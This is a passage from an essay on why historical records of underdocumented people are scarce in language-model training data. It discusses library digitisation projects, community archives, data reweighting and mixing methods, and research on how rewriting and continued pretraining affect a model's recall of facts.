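| All records ever made (5,000 and 2,000) | 16% | 1.8% | 8.9 to 1 |
| All events (10,000 each) | 8% | 0.36% | 22 to 1 |

Each list is harder to find than the one above it. Digital libraries have catalogues, and archives have finding aids for the records they have described. Few lists of lost records survive, for example where a clerk kept a register of letters sent, or where a trade directory named newspapers that no library kept. The last row has no list, because a list of events that nobody recorded would itself be a record of them.

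Researchers can sometimes estimate how many records are missing. A demographer who knows roughly how many infants died in similar populations could estimate how many births Caribbean planters left off their registers. The estimate would show the size of the gap and perhaps its location, but it would not provide any child's name, and no search of a corpus could confirm that a particular child was missing.

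Filtering is the one stage at which documentation could measure an absence exactly, because the builders have the text from both before and after it. They could publish the share of pages that each filter removed by language, region, period or type of record, and keep a sample of the rejected pages for others to read. Dodge and colleagues could audit C4's word list because the corpus's makers had described their method. The European template does not require these figures. It requires companies to describe how they remove illegal content, but expressly excludes the choices they make to improve a model's abilities, which include the quality filters that discard unusual prose and lists of names.

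Good documentation can even make missing records look like evidence that something never happened. The Japanese embassy's reply to the Korean women's groups treated a search that found no records as if it settled the question. A fast search of trillions of tokens could give the same impression much more easily. A search tool could reduce the risk by showing, beside each count of zero, which languages, periods and kinds of record the corpus barely covers.

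### What documentation does change

Documenting a corpus limits what people can claim about a model trained on it. If a developer publishes a list of sources and advertises a model "from 1930", they have to explain why the corpus has so few letters or union newsletters, and critics can identify the omission without guessing. Documentation also makes it possible to trace some errors, as it did with TypewriterLM's wrongly dated volumes.

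Documenting a corpus can change which model someone uses, and for what. A museum in Port-au-Prince that learned that a model's training corpus held almost no Haitian Creole could choose another model, or use this one only to draft labels from documents that its curators supply. The European summaries seldom give enough detail for such a choice, since they can list a language as an example whether the corpus has a million tokens of it or a billion.

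Documentation may also push people to collect what is missing, though the evidence for this is thin. The law has produced more documents. Blankvoort and colleagues found five summaries in January 2026, and the Lab has since counted 80. But richer documentation does not seem to have produced more balanced data. Datasheets and data statements date from 2018, yet the Initiative found no significant improvement in coverage since 2013. A library cannot act on a description of what a corpus contains. The comparison with the press directories is more useful because it lists unscanned newspapers by title, so a library that holds one can scan it next.

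## Collecting the missing material

Once unscanned newspapers have been listed, somebody still has to pay to scan them before they can enter a corpus. Most builders of training data never make that decision, because they collect as much as they can of what is already online. *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020) proposed that they collect as archives do, starting from a mission statement that names the people or subjects whose records the staff will look for. The mission of the Schlesinger Library at Harvard, for example, is to document women's lives.

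Jo and Gebru interviewed archivists at the Hoover archives in California about how they carry out a mission statement. Staff first write a policy on where to search. Curators then judge whether each set of papers is rare, authentic and within the mission, and others go through the accepted papers folder by folder. Archivists also record why they accepted or refused material. Many belong to professional associations that can expel members who break a code of ethics, which gives them some protection against an employer who wants to cut corners.

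Jo and Gebru used WebText, the corpus of pages linked from Reddit on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, as a case study. A 2013 survey had found that Reddit's American users were disproportionately young, male and urban. As a thought experiment, Jo and Gebru described a companion collection of everyday English from Americans who seldom write online, including older people, rural people and recent immigrants. Its staff would ask community archives what they held, send out recording kits and gather oral histories. Jo and Gebru acknowledged that full-time staff are expensive at the scale of a training corpus and that selective collecting gives a great deal of power to whoever does the selecting.

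### Books and newspapers from libraries

The largest recent projects have drawn on books that libraries already held. Google began scanning Harvard Library's books in 2006. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) retrieved the scans and released the text of 983,004 volumes with no known copyright, totalling 242 billion tokens. They flagged 41,366 likely near-duplicates in the wider collection but deleted none, and they published the original OCR text alongside a corrected version, so users can decide what to discard.

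The collection has the most material where libraries already had the most. Of the volumes with a usable date, 89% appeared between 1820 and 1920. English, German and French make up three-quarters of the text. Automatic language detection, which makes mistakes, also found more than a million tokens in each of 230 languages. A million tokens is only about four books, but the multilingual version of C4 has less than that in Javanese.

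By Jo and Gebru's standard, the release is careful stewardship of existing material. Harvard's librarians chose the books over centuries for their own purposes, and Google scanned them. The release adds a great deal about how published nineteenth-century authors saw their time, but much less about people those authors considered unimportant.

Newspapers mention far more ordinary people. For *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) worked with the Boston Public Library on 1,473,635 pages published between 1795 and 1930. Text recognition software often fails to follow narrow columns, so the team trained a small model to cut each page into pieces, 56 on average. Tesseract, an older program, and a small vision-language model then each transcribed every piece, and the team published both versions. Other models labelled the pieces by type and picked out names.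 The vision-language model's text came to 16.3 billion tokens.

A funeral notice from Springfield, Massachusetts, in December 1910 illustrates the gain. The Boston Public Library shows that the older recognised text named Eva Hannan's sister-in-law as "Mrs. Clifford a eyo". The new text reads "Mrs. Clifford Prevost", and it also recovers the minister's full name and the town where the family buried Hannan. On a damaged advertisement, the vision-language model correctly supplied missing letters, but the researchers note that the same mechanism can produce errors.

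Having computers read scanned pages now costs less than scanning fragile ones by hand. Cargnelutti and colleagues estimate that reading about 1.5 million pages on rented computers would cost about $25,000, or $17,000 per million, compared with $250,000 to $800,000 using a leading commercial model. According to WBHM's *Boston Public Library aims to increase access to a vast historic archive*, staff feed fragile documents through a scanner by hand at 300 to 400 pages an hour. At that rate, one operator would need about 2,900 hours to scan a million pages, which would cost more than the $17,000 for reading them unless the operator earned less than $6 an hour. The library holds tens of millions of newspaper pages on microfilm and has digitised roughly three million.

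AI companies also collect material directly from libraries. The News International's *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (2026) relays a *Guardian* report, based on internal documents, that material OpenAI digitised at Oxford's Bodleian Library has gone into its training set. The public learned this eighteen months after the university announced the partnership.

None of these projects has measured what the added text does to a model's knowledge of history. When Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative launched in December 2024, it promised research on how the newspapers affect the "information recall" of AI models, according to infoDOCKET's *A New Research Initiative From the Harvard Law School Library* (2024). The August 2026 report evaluates how well the software processed the pages but doesn't test any model trained on them. Talkie was trained partly on the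 Harvard books, and TypewriterLM almost entirely on Harvard Library scans, but nobody has trained a version of either model without those texts.

### A measured effect in Norway

The best measurement comes from Norway, whose National Library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. The government wanted to know how much copyrighted text helps language models, so that it could design a scheme to pay authors. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each for *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024). The basic corpus had 40 billion words, and the extended one had 82 billion, including books and newspapers that publishers control. A model trained from scratch on the extended corpus scored 6.73% higher on average across a range of skills than one trained on the basic corpus.

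The researchers then continued training the basic model on one kind of text at a time.

| Text added | Words | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.37% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.22% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.52% |
| Fiction | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |

Adding newspapers helped about twice as much as adding non-fiction, with fewer words of text. Some of each gain may come from the extra training rather than the text, because the study lists no model that trained for the same extra time on the basic corpus. Adding fiction also involved extra training, but it lowered the average, though it made the model's writing more varied.

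The benefit nearly vanished when the team started from Mistral 7B, which had already been trained mostly on English. On questions of world knowledge, the version without the publishers' books and newspapers ranked above the one with them. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral's training data already included similar text, or that extra data helps less when a model has already been trained on a lot. Developers who add a local collection to an existing model can therefore expect a smaller gain than the headline figure. The world-knowledge tests included some history, but the team did not score it separately, and much of the added text was recent journalism.

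After seeing the results, some rights-holders asked for their agreements to be reinterpreted. The team removed about a billion words of newspapers, 2.5% of the basic corpus, and trained replacement models, which performed about as well as the originals. Those newspapers may have held the only accounts of thousands of local events, but a test of general skills would not detect their loss.

### Handwriting, speech and community collections

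Handwritten records mention many people who never appeared in print. The Dutch project GLOBALISE has used recognition software to transcribe about five million pages of the Dutch East India Company's papers. Each page transcribed by hand adds text and, as Semnani and colleagues found, helps software read similar pages. No one has yet tested what a general-purpose model learns about the past from such transcripts.

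Where little text exists in a language, collectors can pay people to produce some. African Next Voices, which the Gates Foundation funded with $2.2 million, recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The speakers talked about farming, health and education, because the main aim was to build tools that recognise spoken requests. A speech recogniser trained on the recordings could later transcribe old radio tapes or interviews with elders, but only if someone has kept the tapes or interviews the elders before they die.

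Community archives come closest to what Jo and Gebru had in mind, because the people whom the records describe decide what to keep. More than a million people in Britain reportedly take part in community archives, which include the Black Cultural Archives, founded in 1981, and WISEArchive. Some American funders have sent rural communities equipment for rescuing old audio and video. The usual complaint is that quality falls as the number of contributors grows. A family's account of a strike may well get the date wrong, but a newspaper's may too, and the family may be the only source for who went hungry. No study seems to have tested what a language model gains from a community archive.

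BigScience tried to collect a whole pretraining corpus deliberately. Its ROOTS corpus, on which it trained BLOOM, contains 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants chose and documented the sources of 62% of the text, and took the rest from a web crawl, which they filtered with help from native speakers. English still made up 30%. The Niger-Congo languages, the family that includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, together made up 0.03%. Tumbuka, which people speak in northern Malawi and Zambia, made up 0.00002%, or about 320 kilobytes, less than a typical novel.

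Deliberately including a language helps little if it has little machine-readable text. BigScience also did not train a comparison version of BLOOM on ordinary web pages, so it is unknown whether its careful sourcing improved the model's historical knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to the questions they asked BLOOM, but those questions were English trivia.

### The size of a collection and the size of a corpus

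An Associated Press article quoted in infoDOCKET's *AI Chatbots Need More Books to Learn From* (2025) called Harvard's 242 billion tokens "just a drop" of what the most advanced systems are trained on. Claude Opus 5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, so the shares below are upper limits for a model of that kind. The figures for speech assume 150 words a minute, 1.33 tokens a word and complete transcription.

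| Collection | Tokens | Share of 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard's books | 242 billion | 2.4% |
| Boston's newspapers | 16.3 billion | 0.16% |
| African Next Voices | about 110 million | 0.001% |
| 1,000 oral-history interviews of two hours each | about 24 million | 0.0002% |
| Eva Hannan's funeral notice | about 80 | 0.0000000008% |

Large libraries could still change the mix. HathiTrust's collection has 19 million digitised volumes, which contain about 4.7 trillion tokens if they are as long as Harvard's. Many are in copyright. *Northeastern Library, Partners Receive Grant to Deliver AI-Enabled Access to Digital Books* (Vautour, 2026) describes a five-year, $5 million project to open them to non-commercial research, including by supplying text for specialised language models. Community collections will never reach that size, because the communities did not produce that many pages.

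How well a model recalls a fact depends mainly on how many documents state it, not on those documents' share of the corpus. So 500 pages about one village could teach a model something about it even if they make up a millionth of the corpus. The Harvard book collection is 10,000 times as large as the interview collection, but it may mention any given farm worker once or not at all.

Collecting documents can help obscure subjects the most, because Smith and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in text raises quality by about the same amount. A village with three documents needs 27 more for a tenfold increase, while a battle with 100,000 needs another 900,000. But the researchers found this pattern in scholarly topics, most of them much better documented than a village. It probably overstates the gain for the least documented subjects, where the relevant documents made little difference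 to Kandpal and colleagues' model.

Mrs Hannan's notice is therefore safe on a library's website, where her descendants can find it, but a model trained on it once among trillions of tokens will almost certainly be unable to answer a question about where her family buried her. The notice may not even reach the training data, since filters can discard short, formulaic text. Collectors who want a model to use such a record have to do more than include it in the training data. For example, they could train the model on the collection separately or let it search the collection.

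### More records from the same side

Adding documents can make a description more one-sided. Suppose a corpus has ten documents about the Chinese labourers of German Sāmoa, five by colonial officials and five by descendants and historians. If a library then digitises 95 more official files, the share written by officials rises from 50% to 95%. A model trained on all of them will give "Kuli" a much higher probability than the man's name when referring to one of these labourers, and its answers may exaggerate the imbalance.

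The files are still worth scanning, since Davidson might recover more of the labourers' names from them. The Dutch East India Company's papers, in which officials wrote about people the company ruled or enslaved, are also worth scanning. Historians interpret such records using what they know about the writers, whereas pretraining rewards a model for predicting the writers' next word.

There is some evidence that old text has this effect. Jo and Gebru cite a study in which numerical representations of words learned from historical Google Books and a corpus of American English reproduced stereotypes of Asian people. The researchers who released the Boston newspapers also warn against treating them as a balanced collection on any subject.

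One remedy is to collect for balance, but the result still depends on the people who choose the material. *How can we improve the diversity of archival collections with AI?* (Jaillant, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 survey of British archive staff in which 97.7% identified as white, compared with 87.5% of the whole workforce. Curators do not need to belong to a group to collect its records well, but a profession this uniform is likely to overlook some of what is missing. Jo and Gebru propose having several people share each decision and record it, which is still more scrutiny than most corpora get.

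### What a dataset leaves behind

Since the late 2010s, a movement called "collections as data" has encouraged libraries to publish their holdings in forms that computers can process in bulk. Michelle Caswell, who described the harm of finding oneself absent from archives, argued in a 2023 position paper, *Against Archival Collections as Data*, that this can strip archives of their context and meaning.

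Pretraining is an extreme case of separating records from their context. An archivist keeps a letter beside its reply, in the file where the office put it. Developers usually shuffle the documents in a corpus before training and often split long ones, so the letter and the reply may appear billions of tokens apart, without a date or a sender. A petition that makes sense only beside the order it protests against then appears as an unexplained complaint.

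Some of the loss is avoidable. The Boston dataset stores each piece's position on the page and in the reading order, along with details of the newspaper, and a developer could put the title and date at the start of every notice. But training does not preserve the whole arrangement of an archive, so a researcher who needs it has to go back to the files.

Archivists disagree about how much weight to give such worries. The movement's own Vancouver Statement of 2023, which Jaillant and colleagues quote, asks libraries to guard against "detrimental loss of context" when companies train AI on their collections. Victoria Lemieux and Richard Marciano, who helped found computational archival science, regret that archivists so often associate technology with colonialism, and argue that computers can serve social justice. Each position is reasonable for some uses. A searchable database adds to what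 an archive can do by leading a family to the original file, but a model that has absorbed the file without its source cannot direct anyone back to it.

### Silence by choice

Kieran Hegarty, who studies national web archives, argues against assuming in advance that a silence is a gap to fill. People may be absent because they chose where and with whom to share something. The absence looks the same in a corpus whether someone deleted a blog, kept a family's history within the family, or had their records destroyed by fire.

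People who publish text on the open web may still have expectations about who reads it. Klein and colleagues cite fan-fiction writers, who publish their stories openly but expect some privacy within a close-knit community. They also note that researchers can cause harm by archiving or sharing social media posts about movements such as Black Lives Matter. Collecting material to document a protest might therefore put protesters at risk.

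The best-known guidance for records that belong to a people rather than an individual is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The community should benefit from any use of its data and decide who may use it. Those who work with the data must account for how they use it and should put the community's rights and wellbeing first throughout. CARE complements the older FAIR principles, under which scientists make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A well-labelled archive of sacred songs that anyone can download could satisfy FAIR even if the community never agreed to share them.

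Communities need tools to put such rules into practice. Mukurtu, a free system for managing digital archives, lets Indigenous communities describe items in their own words, mark sensitive ones and decide who may see or share each item. For instance, a photograph of a Catawba women's dance carries the Catawba community's own labels.

In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked the public to read Māori sentences aloud, and in ten days some 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of labelled speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser, which now transcribes Māori with about 92% accuracy. It turned down outside companies that wanted the data, and shares it under a licence, named after *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), that requires the benefits to return to Māori people. The recordings amount to perhaps four million tokens, far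 too few to be noticeable in a general corpus, but they were enough to build a single-purpose tool.

The strongest argument against withholding data is that outsiders will describe the community anyway. El Louadi, writing from Tunis, complains that Africans are left consuming "others' data about their own cultures", and thinks young Africans are more likely to have heard of Napoleon than of Sundiata Keita, who founded the Mali Empire. He proposes creating more African data. Klein and colleagues add that if a model's training data leaves out a group, researchers cannot use the model to learn about that group. Māori already face this risk. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on audio from the web that included more than a thousand hours labelled as Māori, and the people at Te Hiku had no say.

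Te Hiku's example weakens this argument but does not refute it, because the community collected the data and built the tool itself instead of abstaining. Nwulite Obodo, a suite of African licences, also gives language communities options between sharing all their data and sharing none. But licences do little about text that companies have already gathered, and a general chatbot that lacks a community's own records will answer from what missionaries, officials and travellers wrote about it. Communities can publish an account for outsiders and keep their recordings private. This would add their version to a corpus, but unless many people copy or cite it, there will be far more text from the official side.

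## Reweighting and rewriting the text there is

If developers cannot collect more documents about a group, they can make the ones they have count for more. Pollsters do the same when too few young people answer a survey, by giving extra weight to the answers of those who did. A document's weight is the share its group should have divided by the share it has now:

weight = target share ÷ actual share

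Suppose 100 documents in a corpus of 100,000 concern a group, and the developer wants to raise their share from 0.1% to 5%. Each of the 100 gets a weight of 50, and every other document gets a weight of about 0.95. The developer can either show the model each of the 100 documents 50 times as often, which researchers call oversampling, or multiply the penalty for wrong predictions on them by 50.

Weighting makes averages over the corpus less precise, because a few documents now count for so much. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted documents that would give an average of the same precision:

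effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

Here the weights add up to 100,000 and their squares to about 340,000, so the effective sample size falls from 100,000 to about 29,400. The group still has only 100 distinct documents, and a misread surname or a hostile official's opinion in one of them now counts as if 50 documents contained it. If the group had only one document, it would need a weight of 5,000, and the effective sample size would drop to about 400.

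If a group has no documents, its actual share is zero and its weight is undefined, so reweighting cannot restore the infants whom Caribbean planters left off their registers.

### What share a group should have

The formula needs a target, which somebody has to choose. Beelen and colleagues measured digitised British newspapers against the mix in the press directories, against equal shares for every political label, and against a compromise that they call "reweighted" representation. The compromise takes the number of titles c that have a label, out of N titles in all, and calculates

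c ÷ (N + p × c)

The researchers then rescale the results to add up to 100%. If p is zero, the shares are proportional to the number of titles, and as p grows they approach equality. In an invented set of 1,000 titles, 580 are Independent, 400 Liberal and 20 Radical. Setting p to 5 raises the Radical share from 2% to 6%, compared with 33% under equal representation. A label with no titles stays at zero for any value of p.

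The choice of target affects what researchers conclude about a collection. The excess of Liberal papers in the British Newspaper Archive grows over the period when measured against the directories, but shrinks when measured against equal shares. Beelen and colleagues use the compromise only for diagnosis, but suggest that it could guide future scanning. It would help more there than in training, because scanning another Radical paper adds new text, while a weight only makes existing text count more.

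The same choice arises for the two invented groups, A and B, when a finished corpus covers 800 of A's events and 36 of B's. If each event has one document, B accounts for 4.3% of the documents about the two groups.

| Target | B's target share | Weight on each of B's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to digitised records (1,000 and 60) | 5.7% | 1.3 |
| Proportional to records in archives (2,500 and 600) | 19.4% | 4.5 |
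| Proportional to all records ever made (5,000 and 2,000) | 28.6% | 6.6 |
| Proportional to events (10,000 each) | 50% | 11.6 |

Surviving records are the easiest target to measure for reweighting, but matching them preserves the archives' omissions. A target based on population or events corrects for clerks who ignored people, but it requires a census or a good estimate. It also does little for individuals such as Colonel Sans Souci, who was one man among hundreds of thousands.

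Weighting by importance would favour him over General Fressinet, who has far more entries in the Rochambeau papers. But somebody has to judge importance, and the historians who left the Haitian Revolution out of their general histories were judging it too. No target is neutral, so developers should at least publish the one they use. Population is the obvious target for a model that estimates the make-up of a past workforce. For a model that answers questions about individuals, the target matters less than the number of distinct documents, which weighting cannot change.

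### Letting test scores choose the mixture

Developers of language models seldom set targets for groups of people. They weight sources, topics or languages, and mostly look for the mixture that gives the best test scores. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods. The simplest are fixed rules. Proportional sampling leaves each group at its natural size. Temperature sampling raises each share to the power 1/T and rescales, so a higher T lifts small groups more. If one group makes up 0.1% of a corpus and the rest is treated as a single group, the small group's share rises to 0.8% at T = 1.43, the setting for the multilingual model mBERT, and to 11% at T = 3.33, the setting for XLM-R.

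Small groups run out of new text quickly, so the UniMax method aims for equal shares but limits how often any document can repeat. The limit is commonly four, because earlier research found that repeating text up to four times does almost no harm to models. If the training text is the same size as the corpus, that limit means the group with 100 documents could reach only 0.4%, far below the 5% target.

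Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used a small model to find the weights. They first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on the default mixture of The Pile's 22 sources. Then they trained a second model of the same size and adjusted the weights as it learned. At each step, they calculated each source's excess loss, which is how much larger the second model's penalty on that source was than the reference model's. A large excess loss suggests that the source has text that can be learned but that the second model has not learned yet. They multiplied each source's weight by e raised to the power of its excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.1 raised the weight by about 10%, and then rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. They averaged the weights over the whole run and used the averages to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

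The large model scored 6.5 percentage points higher on question-answering and similar tests than a model trained on the default mixture, and matched that model's score after 2.6 times fewer training steps. Finding the weights took 8% as much computing as training the large model. But the weights raised one set of modern web pages from 11% of the mixture to 61%, and cut Project Gutenberg's old books from 2.0% to 0.7% and a collection of American court opinions from 3.9% to 0.4%.

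The large model nevertheless predicted the text of every source better, including those whose weight the method had reduced. But this improvement is an average over all the words in a source, and a model can get better at Victorian prose in general while recalling fewer of the people in it. Excess loss is also a poor guide to records that consist mostly of names. The reference model cannot predict the next surname in a burial register any better than the second model can, so the gap is small and the register's weight falls. The weights also depend on the model used to find them. When Xie and colleagues used a model with a billion parameters, a different collection of web pages gained the most.

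In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method used to choose the training mixture for Olmo 3. They train many models of about 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and recommend at least three models for every topic or source. They use the results to fit a formula that predicts test scores from the mixture, then choose the mixture with the best predicted score within a limit on repeated text. In a trial with 64 groups of text, this improved results by 11.6% over leaving each group at its natural size. The 52 tests used to choose the weights covered mathematics, computer code and common-sense questions. When the researchers loosened the limit on repeats, the share of software text rose and the share of literature fell. They suggest that literature had mainly been filling in for text that raised the scores more. This method gives little reason to include a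 topic that none of the tests covers.

Recent methods differ more in how much computing they need than in their results. *Olmix* cut its number of trial models by 74% by reusing earlier mixtures. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 48.50%, against 48.22% for the best earlier automatic method, and its search used less than a hundredth of the computing. *TANDEM* (2026) offers a reason for such small gains. If every source has plenty of text, equal weights are already among the best solutions, and reweighting matters mainly where a source is small or a model sees it repeatedly. Reweighting should therefore matter for underdocumented people, whose sources are small, but a model soon overfits small sources, learning the exact documents at the expense of anything more general.

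### Protecting the worst-served group

Instead of the average score, a developer can try to raise the lowest one. In Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, the weights depend on how quickly a model is improving at each of several target tasks:

rate of improvement = (penalty before − penalty after) ÷ penalty before

The method measures a task's improvement by the percentage drop in its penalty, so a fall from 4.0 to 3.9 counts as 2.5% and a fall from 2.0 to 1.9 counts as 5%. It gives more weight to the slower task, and then to the training sources that help most with it. It repeats this every hundred steps, so the weight shifts once the slow task catches up. Fan and colleagues used it to mix text in widely used languages to help models learn eight languages with little text. Their models predicted text in those eight languages better than models trained with the other methods they compared.

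This is closer to what an archivist would want, and it could work for history if someone wrote a test for each neglected subject. But the method protects only the tasks on its list. If a test of Haitian history were mostly about Louverture, the model's score could improve steadily while it learned nothing about the African-born rebels.

Reweighting also requires deciding which documents belong to which group. The newspaper directories recorded about 120 political labels, mostly as the papers described themselves, and historians on Beelen's team merged them into seven categories. Builders of web corpora usually have only a page's source and a topic guessed by a classifier. The classifier that Deas and colleagues checked mislabelled lists of search terms as African American Language, so giving the pages it chose a weight of 50 would have repeated those lists 50 times along with people's speech.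 A developer who wanted to give more weight to Sāmoa's Chinese labourers in colonial files would have to find them by the word "Kuli", and would then train the model on each use of that word 50 times.

### Repeating a fact and rewriting it

Oversampling repeats the same sentences, which is a poor way to teach a model facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. The models learned the biographies almost word for word. The researchers then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people and asked them about the other half.

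Models trained on a single version of each biography could hardly answer any of these questions, however large they were or however long they trained. A companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports an average accuracy of 9.7%. Accuracy was 96.6% when the models were trained on five versions of each biography that differed in wording and sentence order.

The difference lies in where a model stores the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal representations and found that models trained on varied versions of each biography attached a person's details to the name. In models trained on only one version, the details were spread over the words of the whole biography, so a question containing only the name did not retrieve them.

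The same experiments suggest that text about well-documented people can help models learn about obscure ones. When some people had several versions of their biography, the models correctly answered more questions about people who had only one. Cutting text about famous people to make room for others could therefore backfire. But the invented people all had the same kind of biography, and a labourer's entry in a colonial file is very different from a celebrity's biography, so the benefit may not carry over to real records.

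Sometimes a model has learned a fact but cannot produce it in the form a question requires. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught two small models the same invented capitals in plain sentences. One had earlier been trained on other facts in five forms, such as questions and commands, and the other had been trained on them only as sentences. When the new facts appeared as list items, the first model completed 97.0% of them and the second 0.2%. Training the second model four times as long did not help. Large commercial models have been trained on facts in many forms, so they may have this problem less than these small models did.

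### Writing new versions with a model

Few obscure people have five biographies, but a language model can write the missing ones. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of rewriting in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, using 36 recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that the models had not seen. Another model turned each document into a textbook passage, a blog post and a set of questions and answers. The researchers then continued training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model under conditions close to its original pretraining, keeping the number of tokens about the documents the same each time, and tested it with multiple-choice questions.

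| Text about the documents | Accuracy on stated facts | Accuracy on inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| The original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| The original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| The original, paraphrases and new genres | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New genres only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrasing barely helped here. Rewriting in new genres helped more, but even the best result is only eight points above no training on stated facts. The model trained on the new genres alone gave a lower probability to the documents' exact phrases than the model trained repeatedly on the original. Someone who wants a model to learn names and dates should therefore keep the original in the training data.

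How much paraphrases help depends on the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update to its parameters. With small batches, Lee and colleagues found that repeating the original helped for about 20 exposures, and then results got sharply worse. With nine paraphrases, results kept improving until about 40 exposures. Large batches dilute each document with other text, which prevents the decline even without paraphrases, so paraphrases add little. Batch size probably explains why earlier studies disagreed. Allen-Zhu and Li saw large gains with batches of 96 passages, while researchers who found that paraphrases did harm used batches of 2,048.

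Where paraphrases do help, a few are enough. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), which taught a Llama model facts about companies, found that accuracy levelled off at about three paraphrases per fact. The strength of the rewriting model also seems to matter little. Lee and colleagues tried eleven versions of rewriting models, and the accuracy of the models trained on their output stayed between 38.5% and 40.5%. They warn that this may not hold for specialised subjects with few sources, where the rewriting model may not understand the document. Many historical records fit that description. A weak model could easily misread "death recorded" in an Old Bailey transcript as an execution, as Naomi Wolf did.

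### What rewriting adds and leaves out

A model that turns a terse record into a textbook passage has to add context, which it takes from its training. Badhe and colleagues cite studies in which models applied Western norms to other places and mixed up the histories of different Indigenous peoples. They also cite studies that found models' opinions lean towards those of educated, wealthy Westerners. A rewritten entry on a Sāmoan labourer could therefore describe him the way models generally describe colonial workers. The next model trained on that text would learn the description as if it were evidence. No study seems to have measured how often this happens with historical documents, but ChatGPT's caption about the "resilience and strength" of enslaved people shows what it might look like.

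Rewriting can also drop details. Lee and colleagues found that the phrases that answered their questions occurred less often in the new genres than in the originals or the paraphrases. Their models still learned better from the new genres, because the documents were long and their ideas were connected. A passenger list has no ideas to explain, and if the new version leaves out a name, the model learns nothing about that passenger from it.

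Rewriting a text does not add new witnesses, either. Gros, a captured official, described Sans Souci as "a very bad lot". If a developer turned that description into a blog post, a textbook passage and a set of questions, four documents would contain the insult, all based on the word of one enemy. Unless the developer had labelled the copies, a reader who searched the corpus would seem to find several sources that agreed.

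Some ways of rewriting avoid most of these risks. Allen-Zhu and Li found that shuffling sentences helped, and so did replacing "he" or "she" with the person's full name. A program can shuffle sentences without inventing anything, although shuffling would garble a story told in order. Software that replaces pronouns can mistake one person for another, but an archivist could check a sample of its changes much faster than a whole invented textbook. For more ambitious rewriting, a developer could compare the names and dates in each new version with those in the original and discard versions that don't match. This would catch some factual errors, but not a change in tone.

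### Training an existing model further

Most institutions cannot afford to train a model from scratch, so they would have to train an existing one further on their collections, which researchers call continued pretraining. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, studied this under conditions that should have made learning easy. They took 100 people and places from Wikipedia, half common in the original training text and half less common, and trained three models on up-to-date versions of 9,171 pages about them. They tested each model after every pass through the pages.

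The models predicted the text better with every pass, but their knowledge did not always improve. They learned facts about a person or place, forgot them and sometimes learned them again. The researchers counted a subject as learned if a model's answers about it reached an average score of 60%. The strongest predictor of learning was how common the subject had been in the original text. The models mostly made small, short-lived gains on less common subjects, and some subjects never reached the threshold in any model.

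The average gains are less discouraging. At its best point, OLMo's score rose by nine points for the less common subjects and seven for the common ones, and in the two Llama models both groups gained about equally. The less common subjects started much lower, so a similar gain left more of them below the threshold. But even they had to appear in at least 1,000 documents to be included, and the study gives no reason to expect better results for a person who appears in only three.

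Further repetition made the results worse. When the researchers trained the smallest model for 100 passes on the subjects' main pages alone, its score peaked at about 38% within the first five passes, then fell to between 20% and 23%. Its accuracy on unrelated questions dropped from 50% to below 30% within ten passes.

An archive that keeps adding people to a model also risks making it forget those added earlier. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a model with 4 billion parameters 20 invented facts, one after another. At the end, the model could answer 1% of questions about the earlier facts if each fact had been taught by repeating one statement, and 46% if each had been taught with 24 varied examples.

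Using varied examples to teach a model later facts raised its retention of an earlier fact by about 38 points, while using them for the original fact made no clear difference. So a model is more likely to retain facts about the first person an archive adds if the archive uses varied examples for the people it adds later.

When the model failed every question about a fact taught by repetition, it typically still kept 69% of the rise in probability that training had given to the original statement. But a slightly raised probability doesn't help a visitor who asks about a great-grandmother. In the Wikipedia experiment, every model answered better when it could read the relevant page along with the question than after any amount of extra training.

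## Looking records up and inferring what is missing

A model can read a document only if a person or software finds it first. In retrieval, software searches a collection when a user asks a question and gives the model the documents it finds. The model can then take a fact from its input even if the fact is not in its parameters, so one surviving document can be enough. For example, a search that found Eva Hannan's funeral notice would let a model answer a question about her burial.

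### From a question to an answer

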